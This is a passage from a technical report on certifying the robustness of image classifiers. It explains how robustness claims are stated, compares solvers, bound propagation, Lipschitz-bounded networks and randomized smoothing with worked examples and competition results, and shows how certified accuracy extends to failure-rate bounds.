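A claim also cannot usefully require a classifier to give the same label to any two almost identical images, because only a classifier that gives every image the same label could satisfy it. Anyone can turn a picture of a car into a picture of an aeroplane through a long series of tiny steps, and if no step may change the label, the aeroplane is still labelled "car". Cullen and colleagues describe a way around this by letting the model abstain. The claim then becomes that two images within distance ε never get different labels unless the model abstains on at least one of them. In effect, the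 line between "car" and "aeroplane" widens into a band where the model gives no answer. The provider also has to report how many ordinary images fall into that band, since a model that always abstains would satisfy the claim.

### The Spanish supervisor's guide

In December 2025, Spain's AI supervisory agency published a non-binding guide to the AI Act's robustness requirement (AESIA, 2025). The guide adopts ISO/IEC's four properties, adds reliability, and applies them to other kinds of AI as well as neural networks. This makes it one of the few documents in which a public authority shows providers what a robustness claim might look like.

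AESIA's guide repeats the example of the rotated car but, at least in the English version, omits the word "within". ISO/IEC's claim covers every rotation within 5 degrees, whereas AESIA's covers images made by rotating the original 5 degrees. Taken literally, that means two images, one turned left and one right, and a developer could check both in a second without a formal proof.

In a longer example, a system sorts complaints into true and false. The provider wants the result to stay the same when the wording changes slightly, and considers it especially serious if the system dismisses a true complaint as false. AESIA's procedure is to select equal numbers of true and false complaints, make new versions by randomly changing 5% of the words using a broad Spanish word list, and study how the system responds. AESIA classes this as sensitivity, but under ISO/IEC's definitions, a label that should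 stay the same is a matter of stability.

The procedure is a reasonable test, but it gives no guarantee. In a 200-word complaint, ten words can be changed, and with a list of 10,000 words there are roughly 10⁵⁶ possible versions. A random sample is unlikely to include the one an attacker would choose. The test also includes some changes that should alter the result. If "stole" becomes "borrowed", the complaint may no longer describe a crime. To turn the test into a provable claim, the provider could allow only approved synonyms and require that no combination of up to ten substitutions changes a "true" to a "false".

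AESIA also extends this example with what it calls a formal method. The provider builds a function, based on the frequency of certain words, that gives the exact result for each complaint in a control group, and then compares the AI system's predictions with the function's. Comparing two models this way may reveal odd disagreements, but it doesn't prove any property over a domain, so it is not a formal method in ISO/IEC's sense.

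Section 5.1 of the guide, "Certification of model robustness", suggests that providers can establish "certain guarantees of robustness". It lists two families of ethical licences, the Hippocratic License and RAIL, and a seal from the Ethicas foundation, but none of these is a robustness guarantee. The licences restrict what people may do with software, for instance by forbidding harmful uses, and don't affect how robust a model's answers are. A seal is certification in the legal sense, so its value depends on what the foundation examined.

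The same section gives three examples of training methods. Two of them, stability training for images and adversarial training for text, may well make a model more robust, but neither yields a bound on the remaining vulnerability. The third, which trains a model against shifts in the whole distribution of its data, comes closest to providing one. Researchers have used it to derive bounds on the average error of sufficiently smooth models, but AESIA presents it only as a training method. A provider who relied on this section could end up with many certificates but no claim about the model's behaviour.

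An annex to the guide is much more useful because it contains a good definition of a perturbation set. AESIA explains there that, to assess a disturbance formally, a provider needs a function that describes how the disturbance alters the input, with a parameter that stays within limits.

### What pixel bounds leave out

Most certificates use a norm bound, a single number that limits the overall size of a change. The simplest norm bound limits the change to each colour value, as in the example of two steps out of 255. Another common bound limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which lets a few pixels change a lot or many pixels change a little. According to Cullen and colleagues, researchers like norm bounds because they apply to many kinds of system, make attacks easy to construct and roughly match what people can notice. Norm bounds also make proofs easier, since a verifier only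 has to start with an upper and a lower limit for each pixel.

The main objection to certified robustness is that real failures aren't confined to these limits. Snow, a new camera or a sticker can change some pixels completely, and an attacker has no reason to stay inside the set that a provider has certified. A larger bound doesn't solve the problem. When a stop sign tilts by a few degrees, pixels along its edge change from red to the colour of whatever is behind it. A per-pixel bound large enough to allow those changes would also allow almost every possible picture, including pictures of other signs, and no useful classifier could give them all the same label. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about changes of viewpoint.

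Ordinary changes in lighting can cause more errors than an attacker can. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment with the ten most common classes in a collection of German traffic signs, in which the brightness changed between night and day photographs. Standard classifiers got only about 50% right. A certificate covering changes of up to two steps out of 255 in each pixel value would not have predicted this result.

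An attacker whose changes are tiny in one norm can still fall outside a certificate stated in another. Cullen and colleagues work out how far a guarantee in one norm carries over to another. For an image with d colour values, a guarantee for Euclidean length r covers changes to every value at once only up to r/√d per value. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has about 150,000 values, so a certified radius of 1.0, which would be among the better results on ImageNet, guarantees only about 0.0026 per value. That is two thirds of one step on the 0 to 255 scale, so an attacker who moves every value by a single step is already outside the radius.

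They conclude that certificates may currently offer more "security theater" than security. They also warn that a certificate can help an attacker by showing where no misleading change exists, which narrows the search. They would therefore show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A provider could probably still publish the claim and the overall certified accuracy while keeping each input's radius confidential.

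*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) offers the best defence of norm bounds. It argues that robustness to small, bounded changes is a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. This seems right. If an invisible change can make a classifier misread a stop sign, it is hard to trust the same classifier in snow. But a provider should not present meeting this requirement as more than a minimal achievement.

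### Certificates for rotation, camera movement and stickers

The more ambitious reply to the objection is to certify the changes that actually occur. A rotation may alter thousands of pixels, but it depends on only one number, the angle. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, describes a tool that uses this fact. For every pixel, the tool finds two straight lines that enclose its value as the angle varies. It fits the lines to a sample of angles, then moves them apart so that they also hold for the angles in between, by a margin based on the fastest rate at which the pixel can change. A verifier then checks every image that fits between the lines.

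| Test images | Rotations covered | Correct without rotation | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | up to 30° either way | 98% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | up to 10° | 74% | 65% |
| TinyImageNet, photographs in 200 classes | up to 5° | 59% | 18% |

The tool certified every digit image that the network classified correctly. The result in the last row is much weaker, even though the rotation is smaller. Each result comes from only the first 100 test images, so the percentages are rough. The new tool takes less than 8 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image, while an older one needed about 40 minutes.

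The result also depends on how finely the tool divides the range of inputs. It certified 86% of the images when it split the 60-degree range for the digits into 6-degree slices, and 98% when it used 1-degree slices. The network and the claim were the same in both cases, so an assessor who sees a low figure should ask about the tool's settings before attributing the figure to the model.

Moving a camera differs from rotating a flat image. Durand and colleagues, from the aircraft maker Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence, certify changes in the camera's position and angle. Their method uses a simple formula, called a homography, that relates two views of a flat surface, so it suits traffic signs, road markings and runways. It assumes that the lens distortion is known and that nothing comes between the camera and the surface as the camera moves. Using this method, they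 found that a classifier for runway images and some networks from VNN-COMP, a competition for verification tools, were vulnerable to camera movement.

Brightness changes are easier to certify. If the whole image gets lighter or darker by a common factor, each pixel's value follows a straight line until it reaches black or white, so the enclosing lines can be very tight. A blur of adjustable width also has a single parameter. Snow and fog are harder because nobody has an exact formula for them. A provider can certify a model against simulated snow, but must show separately that the simulation resembles real snow.

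An attacker can print anything on a sticker, so the provider's claim has to limit the sticker's size instead. Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and the model separately classifies vertical strips of it, each 4 pixels wide. One strip starts at every column, wrapping around at the edge, and each of the 32 classifications counts as one vote. A sticker 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. At worst, all 8 votes move from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. If the winner leads by more than 16 votes, no sticker of that width can change the result, whatever is printed on it. This method lowers accuracy, because a narrow strip shows very little of the sign.

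### A claim for a traffic-sign classifier

Suppose a company wants to make a claim about the part of a car's software that identifies traffic signs. Another program has already found the sign and cut it out of the camera image. A full claim might read like this:

- **System.** Version 3.1 of the network, which takes a colour image of 48 by 48 pixels and returns one of ten labels.
- **Domain.** Daylight photographs from one named camera model, taken 10 to 40 metres from a sign that is at least 70% visible.
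- **Inputs checked.** 2,000 photographs from this domain, which the company selected by a documented random procedure and did not use in training.
- **Changes.** Every rotation up to 5 degrees either way, combined with every brightness change up to 20% and then any further change of up to two steps out of 255 per colour value.
- **Behaviour.** The label stays correct for at least 85% of the photographs, and for each of these it does so under every combination of the changes.
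- **Strength.** A proof for each photograph, with no sampling of the changes.

In symbols, the claim about photograph xᵢ with correct label yᵢ is

f( (1 + b) · R(xᵢ, θ) + δ ) = yᵢ

for every angle θ between −5° and 5°, every b between −0.2 and 0.2, and every δ whose entries lie between −2/255 and 2/255. Here f is the network, R rotates the image, and the software cuts off any values below black or above white. The company also has to specify how R calculates pixels that fall between the original ones, and what it puts in the empty corners. Durand and colleagues fill them with black in their illustrations, which no real camera does.

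The word "combined" matters because separate proofs for rotation and for brightness would not cover a tilted sign in bright sun. The draft of Part 3 likewise requires developers to test both single disturbances and meaningful combinations of them.

Anyone can now try to refute the claim. One harmful combination of θ, b and δ disproves it for one photograph, and 301 such photographs out of 2,000 disprove it as a whole. To prove it, the company needs certificates for 1,700 photographs. If it has proofs for 1,650 photographs and counterexamples for 150, and the verifier returns no answer for the other 200, the claim is neither proved nor disproved. The rotation results above suggest that an undecided claim is quite likely.

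Even if the company proves it, the claim leaves out a good deal:

- Night, snow, fog, dirt on the lens and any other camera model.
- Stickers, graffiti and branches that cover part of the sign.
- Signs seen from the side, because a change of viewpoint is not a rotation of the image.
- Signs outside the ten classes, and pictures of signs on advertisements, to which the network still has to give one of its ten labels.
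- Photographs outside the 2,000, including those from the same camera on the same road.
- Mistakes by the program that finds the sign, which may cut it out badly or miss it altogether.
- What the car does next. It sees each sign in many successive frames, and the claim concerns one frame at a time.
- Which errors make up the remaining 15%. All 300 of those photographs could show stop signs, unless the company adds a separate minimum for each class.

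## Computing the certificate: exact proof, bounds and sampling

Once a provider has written down the inputs, the changes and the behaviour, a program has to determine whether the claim is true. For a classifier, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier chooses the correct label whenever the margin is positive, so proving robustness at one input means proving that the lowest margin anywhere in the perturbation set is positive.

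An exact solver computes the lowest margin, or at least its sign. Bound propagation computes a lower bound on that margin, which is enough for a certificate if the bound is positive. Randomized smoothing takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input and uses a formula to certify the vote, without analysing the network itself.

### A network small enough to check by hand

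Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

margin = 2h₁ − 0.45h₂

ReLU, the most common building block of image networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the input x = (0.6, 0.2), h₁ is 0.4 and h₂ is 0.8, so the margin is 0.44. The claim is that the margin stays positive when x₁ and x₂ each move by up to 0.1, so x₁ ranges from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0.1 to 0.3.

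### Exact solvers

A ReLU neuron is "on" when its incoming value is positive and "off" otherwise. Once a solver fixes the state of every neuron, the network becomes a single linear formula, whose minimum is easy to find.

In the small network, x₁ − x₂ never falls below 0.2 and x₁ + x₂ never falls below 0.6, so both neurons are on throughout. The margin is then

2(x₁ − x₂) − 0.45(x₁ + x₂) = 1.55x₁ − 2.45x₂

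and it is lowest where x₁ is smallest and x₂ is largest. At (0.5, 0.3) it equals 0.775 − 0.735 = 0.04. That is above zero, so the claim is true and the solver has proved it. The same formula also gives the certified radius. If each input may move by ε, the lowest margin is 0.44 − 4ε, which reaches zero at ε = 0.11. At ε = 0.12 the solver would return a counterexample instead, the input (0.48, 0.32), where the margin is −0.04.

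Real networks have many neurons that can be on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Satisfiability solvers handle these by trial. The solver assumes a state for one neuron after another and checks whether any allowed input fits the assumptions and gives a wrong label. When it hits a contradiction, it records the combination responsible and never tries it again. Mixed-integer solvers, which come from the optimisation of timetables and supply chains, give each neuron a switch a that can only be 0 or 1. If z is the incoming value and l and u are its lowest and highest possible values, with l below zero and u above it, four conditions capture the ReLU output h exactly:

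h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u·a,  h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

The constraints force h to equal z when a = 1 and to equal zero when a = 0. The solver then searches over the switch settings.

The resulting certificate means that no change in the set alters the label. The solver needs the complete architecture and every weight to produce it. When the solver fails, it is usually because it runs out of time. With 30 undecided neurons there are about a billion combinations of states, and with 300 there are more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Solvers skip most of these combinations, but no known method can always skip enough to finish in time.

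### Why no exact method is always fast

Computing a certificate is difficult because a network can contain a logic puzzle. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of test problems that each begin with a 3-SAT problem. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false values can satisfy every condition in a long list. A typical condition is "A or B or not C".

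Each variable in the puzzle becomes an input to the network, with 0 for false and 1 for true. The condition "A or B or not C" fails only when A and B are 0 and C is 1. A single neuron computing ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in every other. One such neuron per condition, plus a few more that rule out inputs strictly between 0 and 1, gives a network that has a "bad" input exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every such puzzle, and computer scientists have looked for such a method for half a century without finding one.

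A proposed bad input is easy to check by running the network on it once. A problem that is as hard to solve as 3-SAT but whose solutions are easy to check is called NP-complete. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits Katz and colleagues (2017) with the proof that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete.

This makes the two possible answers very different as evidence. An assessor can confirm a counterexample in a second because it is a single input, while a proof of robustness may rest on millions of cases that only the solver has checked. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is to require tools to output proofs that another program can check.

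Problems are usually easier than the worst case, though. Four tools in the 2026 competition solved all 100 of these puzzle networks, some with as many as 100 variables.

### Bound propagation

The cheapest alternative is to push ranges through the network instead of single numbers. In the small network, h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and h₂ between 0.6 and 1.0. The lowest conceivable margin combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂:

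2 × 0.2 − 0.45 × 1.0 = −0.05

This is below zero, so interval bounds do not prove the claim, even though the exact calculation showed it is true. h₁ reaches 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.5, and h₂ reaches 1.0 only when x₁ is 0.7, so no input produces both values. Interval bounds do not account for both neurons depending on the same x₁, and this kind of loss accumulates from layer to layer. Even in this small example, it shrinks the certified radius from 0.11 to about 0.09.

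Better tools keep track of the inputs by storing two linear formulas in the original inputs for every neuron, one that stays below the neuron's value and one that stays above it. In this example, the formulas recover 1.55x₁ − 2.45x₂ and the exact answer, 0.04. They stop being exact when a neuron may be on or off. Suppose its incoming value z ranges from −1 to 3. The graph of ReLU bends at zero, so no single line matches it, and the tool encloses it between two. The upper line runs from 0 at z = −1 to 3 at z = 3. The lower line passes through zero and may have any slope between 0 and 1. The gap between the lines makes the bound loose. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the competition in both 2025 and 2026, adjusts the slopes automatically to keep the bound as tight as possible.

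If the bound is still negative and an attack finds no counterexample, the tool can cut the problem into pieces and bound each one separately. This is called branch-and-bound. Splitting the range of x₁ is enough to rescue even the crude interval method:

| Range of x₁ | Lowest margin by intervals | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | −0.05 | Split |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.15 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | −0.005 | Split again |
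| 0.55 to 0.6 | 0.095 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 0.55 | 0.0175 | Proved |

The three proved pieces cover the whole range, so the claim holds. Splitting inputs works when there are few of them. An image has thousands, so tools for images split neurons instead, with one piece assuming that a neuron is on and the other that it is off. Each split removes one source of looseness, and after enough splits none remains.

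With unlimited time, branch-and-bound on a ReLU network is an exact method, so exact and bound-based methods now overlap considerably. α,β-CROWN, for example, starts with bounds that are quick to compute, then branches, and uses a mixed-integer solver for some of the smaller networks.

A certificate computed from bounds gives the same guarantee as one from an exact solver. Both methods require the same access, but the bounding tool also needs a valid pair of enclosing lines for every operation in the network. When it fails, it typically returns "unknown", and a provider who stops at bounds that take little compute will get many such results.

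### Training a network so that it can be certified

The tightness of the bounds depends heavily on the network's weights, so developers can train for it. Certified training uses the bounds to compute the worst-case margin at every step and adds a penalty when that margin is too low. The simplest version uses plain intervals. It works surprisingly well because training finds weights for which even interval bounds are fairly tight, but it restricts the network so much that accuracy on unperturbed inputs falls. Newer versions combine the interval penalty with standard adversarial training.

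Ladner and colleagues report results for six networks trained this way, each checked on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of them classify CIFAR-10 photographs with changes of up to two steps out of 255. The smaller one has an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%, both higher than those of the network by Melis and colleagues. The wider one has a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.37%, but a lower certified accuracy, 60.28%.

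The verifier ran out of time on 14.33% of the wider network's images, against 6.58% for the smaller one, so the wider network is not necessarily less robust. If every undecided image were robust, the wider network would reach 74.6% and the smaller one 72.6%.

The undecided cases also take a lot of computing time. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks hit the time limit, using almost 35 days in total.

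### Networks with a built-in limit

A more radical approach is to design the network so that its outputs cannot change quickly as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the margin is 0.44 and its Lipschitz constant is at most 2.9, no input change shorter than 0.44 / 2.9 ≈ 0.15 can bring the margin to zero.

For the small network, with changes measured by their Euclidean length, the first layer magnifies any change by √2 and the output layer by at most 2.05, and the product is 2.9. The resulting radius of 0.15 is the true distance to the decision boundary because the first layer stretches every direction equally. Ordinary networks stretch some directions far more than others, so multiplying the worst case of each layer gives a huge constant and a radius too small to be useful.

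Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid this by keeping their layers orthogonal, or close to it. An orthogonal layer rotates or reflects its input without changing any lengths, so the product stays at 1. Brau and colleagues illustrate the effect with one CIFAR-10 photograph. A standard network had a margin of 10.2 on it, but a change of length 0.07 eliminated that margin. A Lipschitz-bounded network's answer was guaranteed for changes of length up to 0.24.

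The certificate is again a proof covering every change within the radius. Computing it takes one ordinary run of the network, since the margin is already in the output and the constant is known in advance. This makes the method suitable for certifying each incoming X-ray during use, which branch-and-bound is too slow to do. However, a provider cannot apply the method to a finished model, and has to choose the architecture and train the network for it from the start. If training leaves the margins small, the certificates are valid but their radii are too small to be useful. A program that underestimates the constant is dangerous because it will report too large a radius.

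The main objection to networks of this kind used to be that they did not scale. Hu and colleagues note that most earlier ones had at most 32 million parameters and gained little from growing. Their LipNeXt has up to two billion. Its training updates keep its orthogonal matrices orthogonal, and it replaces convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image. The largest version takes about 18 minutes to train on one pass through ImageNet's training images, using a machine with eight H100 chips. Standard attention layers, which nearly all language models use, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii close to those of convolutional networks.

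### Randomized smoothing

Smoothing treats the network as a sealed box. The method of Cohen and colleagues turns any classifier, called the base model, into a new one by the following steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ, such as 0.25 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
2. Make many copies of the image and add fresh random noise to every colour value of each copy.
3. Run the base model on all the copies and count the labels. The most common label is the smoothed model's answer.
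4. From the counts, compute a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets that label. If p is not above one half, abstain.
5. Report the certified radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.977 becomes about 2. The original theorem also uses an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up label. The shorter formula assumes the worst case, in which the runner-up has all the probability that the top label does not.

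The argument behind the formula is short. Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The attacker wants the winner's probability to fall below one half, and the question is how fast it can fall for the least favourable base model imaginable. Cohen and colleagues show that this worst model divides the images by a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For that model, the probability drops from p to

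Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

which stays above one half as long as the length of δ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Any real base model does at least as well. Nothing in the argument depends on what is inside the box, which is why smoothing works at any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

Now suppose a provider draws 100,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.25, accepts an error probability of 0.001, and every copy gets the same label. If the true probability were p, the chance of such a unanimous run would be p to the power 100,000. The lower bound is the value at which that chance equals 0.001:

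p = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993

Φ⁻¹ of this is about 3.81, so the radius is 0.25 × 3.81 ≈ 0.95. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this noise level, because it is the result when every sample returns the same class. Ten times as many samples would raise the maximum only to about 1.09.

| Copies that agree, out of 100,000 | Certified radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.06 |
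| 99,000 | 0.57 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 |

A provider who needs a larger radius has to add more noise, and noise destroys information. In the 2019 ImageNet experiments, ordinary accuracy was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0. The noise is also far larger than the adversarial changes it protects against, and largely masks them. On an image with 150,000 colour values, noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical length of about 97, roughly a hundred times the best possible radius.

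The certificate asserts that, with 99.9% confidence, the smoothed model gives this image the same label under every change shorter than R. The remaining 0.1% is the chance that the sampling was unlucky and the certificate is false. It does not mean that one attack in a thousand gets through. A provider who certifies 2,000 photographs at this level should expect up to two false certificates among them. (Sampling can also estimate how often random changes cause errors, as *Bounding the Black Box* proposes, but that supports a claim about a failure rate, not a certified radius.)

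The guarantee covers only the smoothed model, not the base model. This is probably the easiest thing to get wrong in a technical file. If the traffic-sign company smooths version 3.1 of its network, certifies the result and then ships version 3.1 without the noise and the vote, the product in the car has no guarantee. The base model may give a wrong answer when each pixel changes by a single step, even though its smoothed version is certified. To keep the certificate, the company has to ship the smoothed model, which runs the network many times for every answer. An answer without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image than a certificate does, but at 1,000 images per second, a certificate based on 100,000 copies takes 100 seconds.

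Smoothing may also have a weaker claim to official recognition. According to ISO/IEC's 2022 draft of its standard on formal methods, statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. The draft's list of formal methods includes solvers and abstract interpretation, the family to which bound propagation belongs, but not smoothing. A provider citing that standard would have a stronger case with a proof from a solver or bound propagation.

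### How large a network tools can handle

VNN-COMP is the best public record of what verifiers can do. In 2025, eight teams entered and one withdrew (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 results cover thirteen tools. The organisers run every tool on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each case that usually ranges from seconds to several minutes. A case counts as solved if the tool proves the property or finds a counterexample.

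α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the 2026 competition. Its results on some of the groups show where the difficulty lies:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs that can vary | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an ImageNet classifier | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Generators of road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Malware classifiers | 0.1 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 of 150 |
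| Classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16, which was already among the 2025 benchmarks, has nearly two thousand times as many as the transformers, and the tool solved all of its cases. However, some of those cases let only a single pixel change, so solving them is little evidence about changes to a whole photograph. The organisers' descriptions also show that the people who proposed the transformer and CIFAR-100 cases had removed the easy ones. The number of neurons that can switch state within the perturbation set seems to matter most, and it depends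 on the size of the set, the training and the kind of layers.

*Bounding the Black Box* argues for sampling partly on the ground that formal verification becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. These results contradict that as a general rule, though it is still true of the hardest claims. In all 36 traffic-sign cases that were solved, the tools found a counterexample. No tool proved any of those classifiers robust on any image in the set, which is a concern for a company that hopes to certify 85% of its photographs.

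A provider without a specialist team should also expect weaker results than the winner's. One entrant, SuperSimple, was built to show what a basic pipeline can do. It runs a standard attack, then tries bound propagation without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182 but only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982, because breaking a network is still much easier than certifying one. Good verifiers may be getting easier to build, since two people had Claude Code write the runner-up, vibecheck, over two months.

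A tool may label a result "verified" without having proved it. SobolBox, another entrant, searches for the extremes of a network's output by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its positive results as high-confidence but unsound. An assessor who sees "verified" in a test report should ask whether the result is a proof.

### How accurate certified models are

The method with the best certified accuracy depends on the kind of change. In the table below, "per value" means that every colour value may change by up to the stated amount, and "length" means the Euclidean length of the whole change.

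| Images | Changes covered | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per value | Certified training, then branch-and-bound | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Certified training, then branch-and-bound | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Length 108/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | Length 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
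| ImageNet | Length 1.0 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Length 1.0 | Randomized smoothing, 2019 | 57% | 37% |

The 81.7% and the 66.0% are not directly comparable because they cover different kinds of change to the image. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by only about two thirds of a step, whereas the per-value guarantee behind the 66.0% allows two full steps. But the per-value guarantee does not cover an attacker who changes a single value by all 36 steps.

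On ImageNet at length 1.0, smoothed models from 2019 still beat the strict proofs of 2026 by a wide margin, and newer smoothed models should be further ahead. A provider who insists on a strict proof for large photographs gives up a lot of accuracy.

More training data helps, up to a point. The 92.7% model was trained partly on generated images, and Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also put the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for a model trained on 300 million generated images. The best network in the table has a certified accuracy of less than half that figure at 8/255 per value, the usual size for that comparison.

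### Choosing a method

The claim alone often determines the method. The traffic-sign company wants to cover combinations of rotation, brightness and small pixel changes. A Euclidean radius does not describe that set, so neither a Lipschitz constant nor Gaussian smoothing fits, and the company needs bounds with branching. If it had bought the network from a supplier who keeps the weights secret, it could only submit images and read the labels. Smoothing would then be the only method left, and the company would have to restate its claim as a radius and ship the smoothed model.

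| Method | Model size | Access needed | What the certificate covers | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | Small, or larger if few neurons can switch state | All weights and the architecture | Every change in a precisely defined set | Runs out of time |
| Bound propagation alone | Millions of parameters, if training made the bounds tight | All weights, and only operations the tool supports | The same | Returns "unknown" for true claims |
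| Bounds with branch-and-bound | Millions of parameters, and 138 million in one case | The same | The same | Runs out of time on the hardest inputs |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | Up to two billion parameters, without standard attention layers | Control over design and training | Every change up to a Euclidean length | Small radius or low ordinary accuracy |
| Randomized smoothing | Any model that can run thousands of times per input | Submitting inputs and reading labels | Every change up to a Euclidean length, for the smoothed model only, at a stated confidence | Noise lowers accuracy, and the sample size caps the radius |

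## From certified test inputs to a failure rate in use

Whichever method a provider chooses, each certificate covers only one input, but a regulator usually wants to know how often the system will fail in use. The traffic-sign company's claim covers only its 2,000 photographs, and its cars will see millions of other images. Statistical methods can extend the result to those images, but only under assumptions the provider has to defend.

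### From a test set to the whole domain

Suppose a provider draws 1,000 images at random from the operating domain, and the model classifies 700 of them correctly with a certificate. Its certified accuracy is 70%, but another 1,000 images would give a slightly different figure. For a share p measured on n images, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n )

which here gives 70% ± 2.8 points, or 67.2% to 72.8%. If many providers each drew a fresh sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true share. Halving the width takes four times as many images.

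This already gives the regulator an upper bound on the failure rate under changes in the perturbation set, because an image with the right label and a certificate cannot fail under any of them. With a one-sided version of the formula (1.645 in place of 1.96), the provider can state with 95% confidence that at most 32.4% of images from the domain could fail this way. The bound holds even against an attacker whose changes stay within the set.

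A failure rate of 32.4% is far too high for most purposes. Bounding failures at one in a million this way would take a certified accuracy above 99.9999%, and even LipNeXt reached only 81.7% on CIFAR-10, for very small changes to the input. A provider who wants to claim a low rate has to claim instead that the system rarely fails under disturbances that occur by chance.

The simplest evidence for a low failure rate is a long test without failures. If n independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate p is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 4.6/n with 99% confidence. The 95% bound comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, as with a unanimous vote in randomized smoothing. A provider who tests 3,000 randomly disturbed photographs without an error can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most one in a thousand. A single error raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.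 The provider has to fix n beforehand, because the formula does not hold if they keep adding photographs until the result looks good, or retrain after each failure and report only the last run.

### What the interval assumes

Both formulas assume independent samples. Photographs from one drive share a road, a camera and the weather, so their results tend to be similar. Suppose the 1,000 photographs come from 100 drives, ten from each, and results within a drive have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5. That leaves the equivalent of 182 independent photographs, and the interval widens from ±2.8 points to ±6.7.

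The samples must also come from the operating domain. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, criticised the draft AI Act for never mentioning random sampling. They want every provider to describe in words how to gather each random sample, precisely enough that outside engineers would all understand the description the same way. For a medical product, it would cover the X-ray machine's specification and how staff position the patient. The provider would then derive minimum performance figures from a risk analysis and test the finished model on samples not used in its development.

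Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification, even carefully composed ones, because information about a commercially important test set eventually leaks into training. One of them works for the certification company TÜV Austria, which might well gain from a rule requiring fresh tests, but the objection is sound. It also applies to most published certified accuracies, because researchers have developed their methods against the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for years.

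Even a fresh sample can fail to match the operational profile, which is reliability engineers' term for the probability distribution of inputs and conditions in actual use. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o, which scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user whose questions resembled the first set 80% of the time and the second set 20% of the time would get about 84% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get about 62%.

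Finally, a reliability claim holds only if neither the domain nor the system drifts, so Zhao recommends that every claim list the changes that would trigger a new assessment. The reference labels must also be accurate, because if one label in a thousand is wrong, a test provides little evidence about failure rates below one in a thousand.

### A tolerable rate, and two tools to check it

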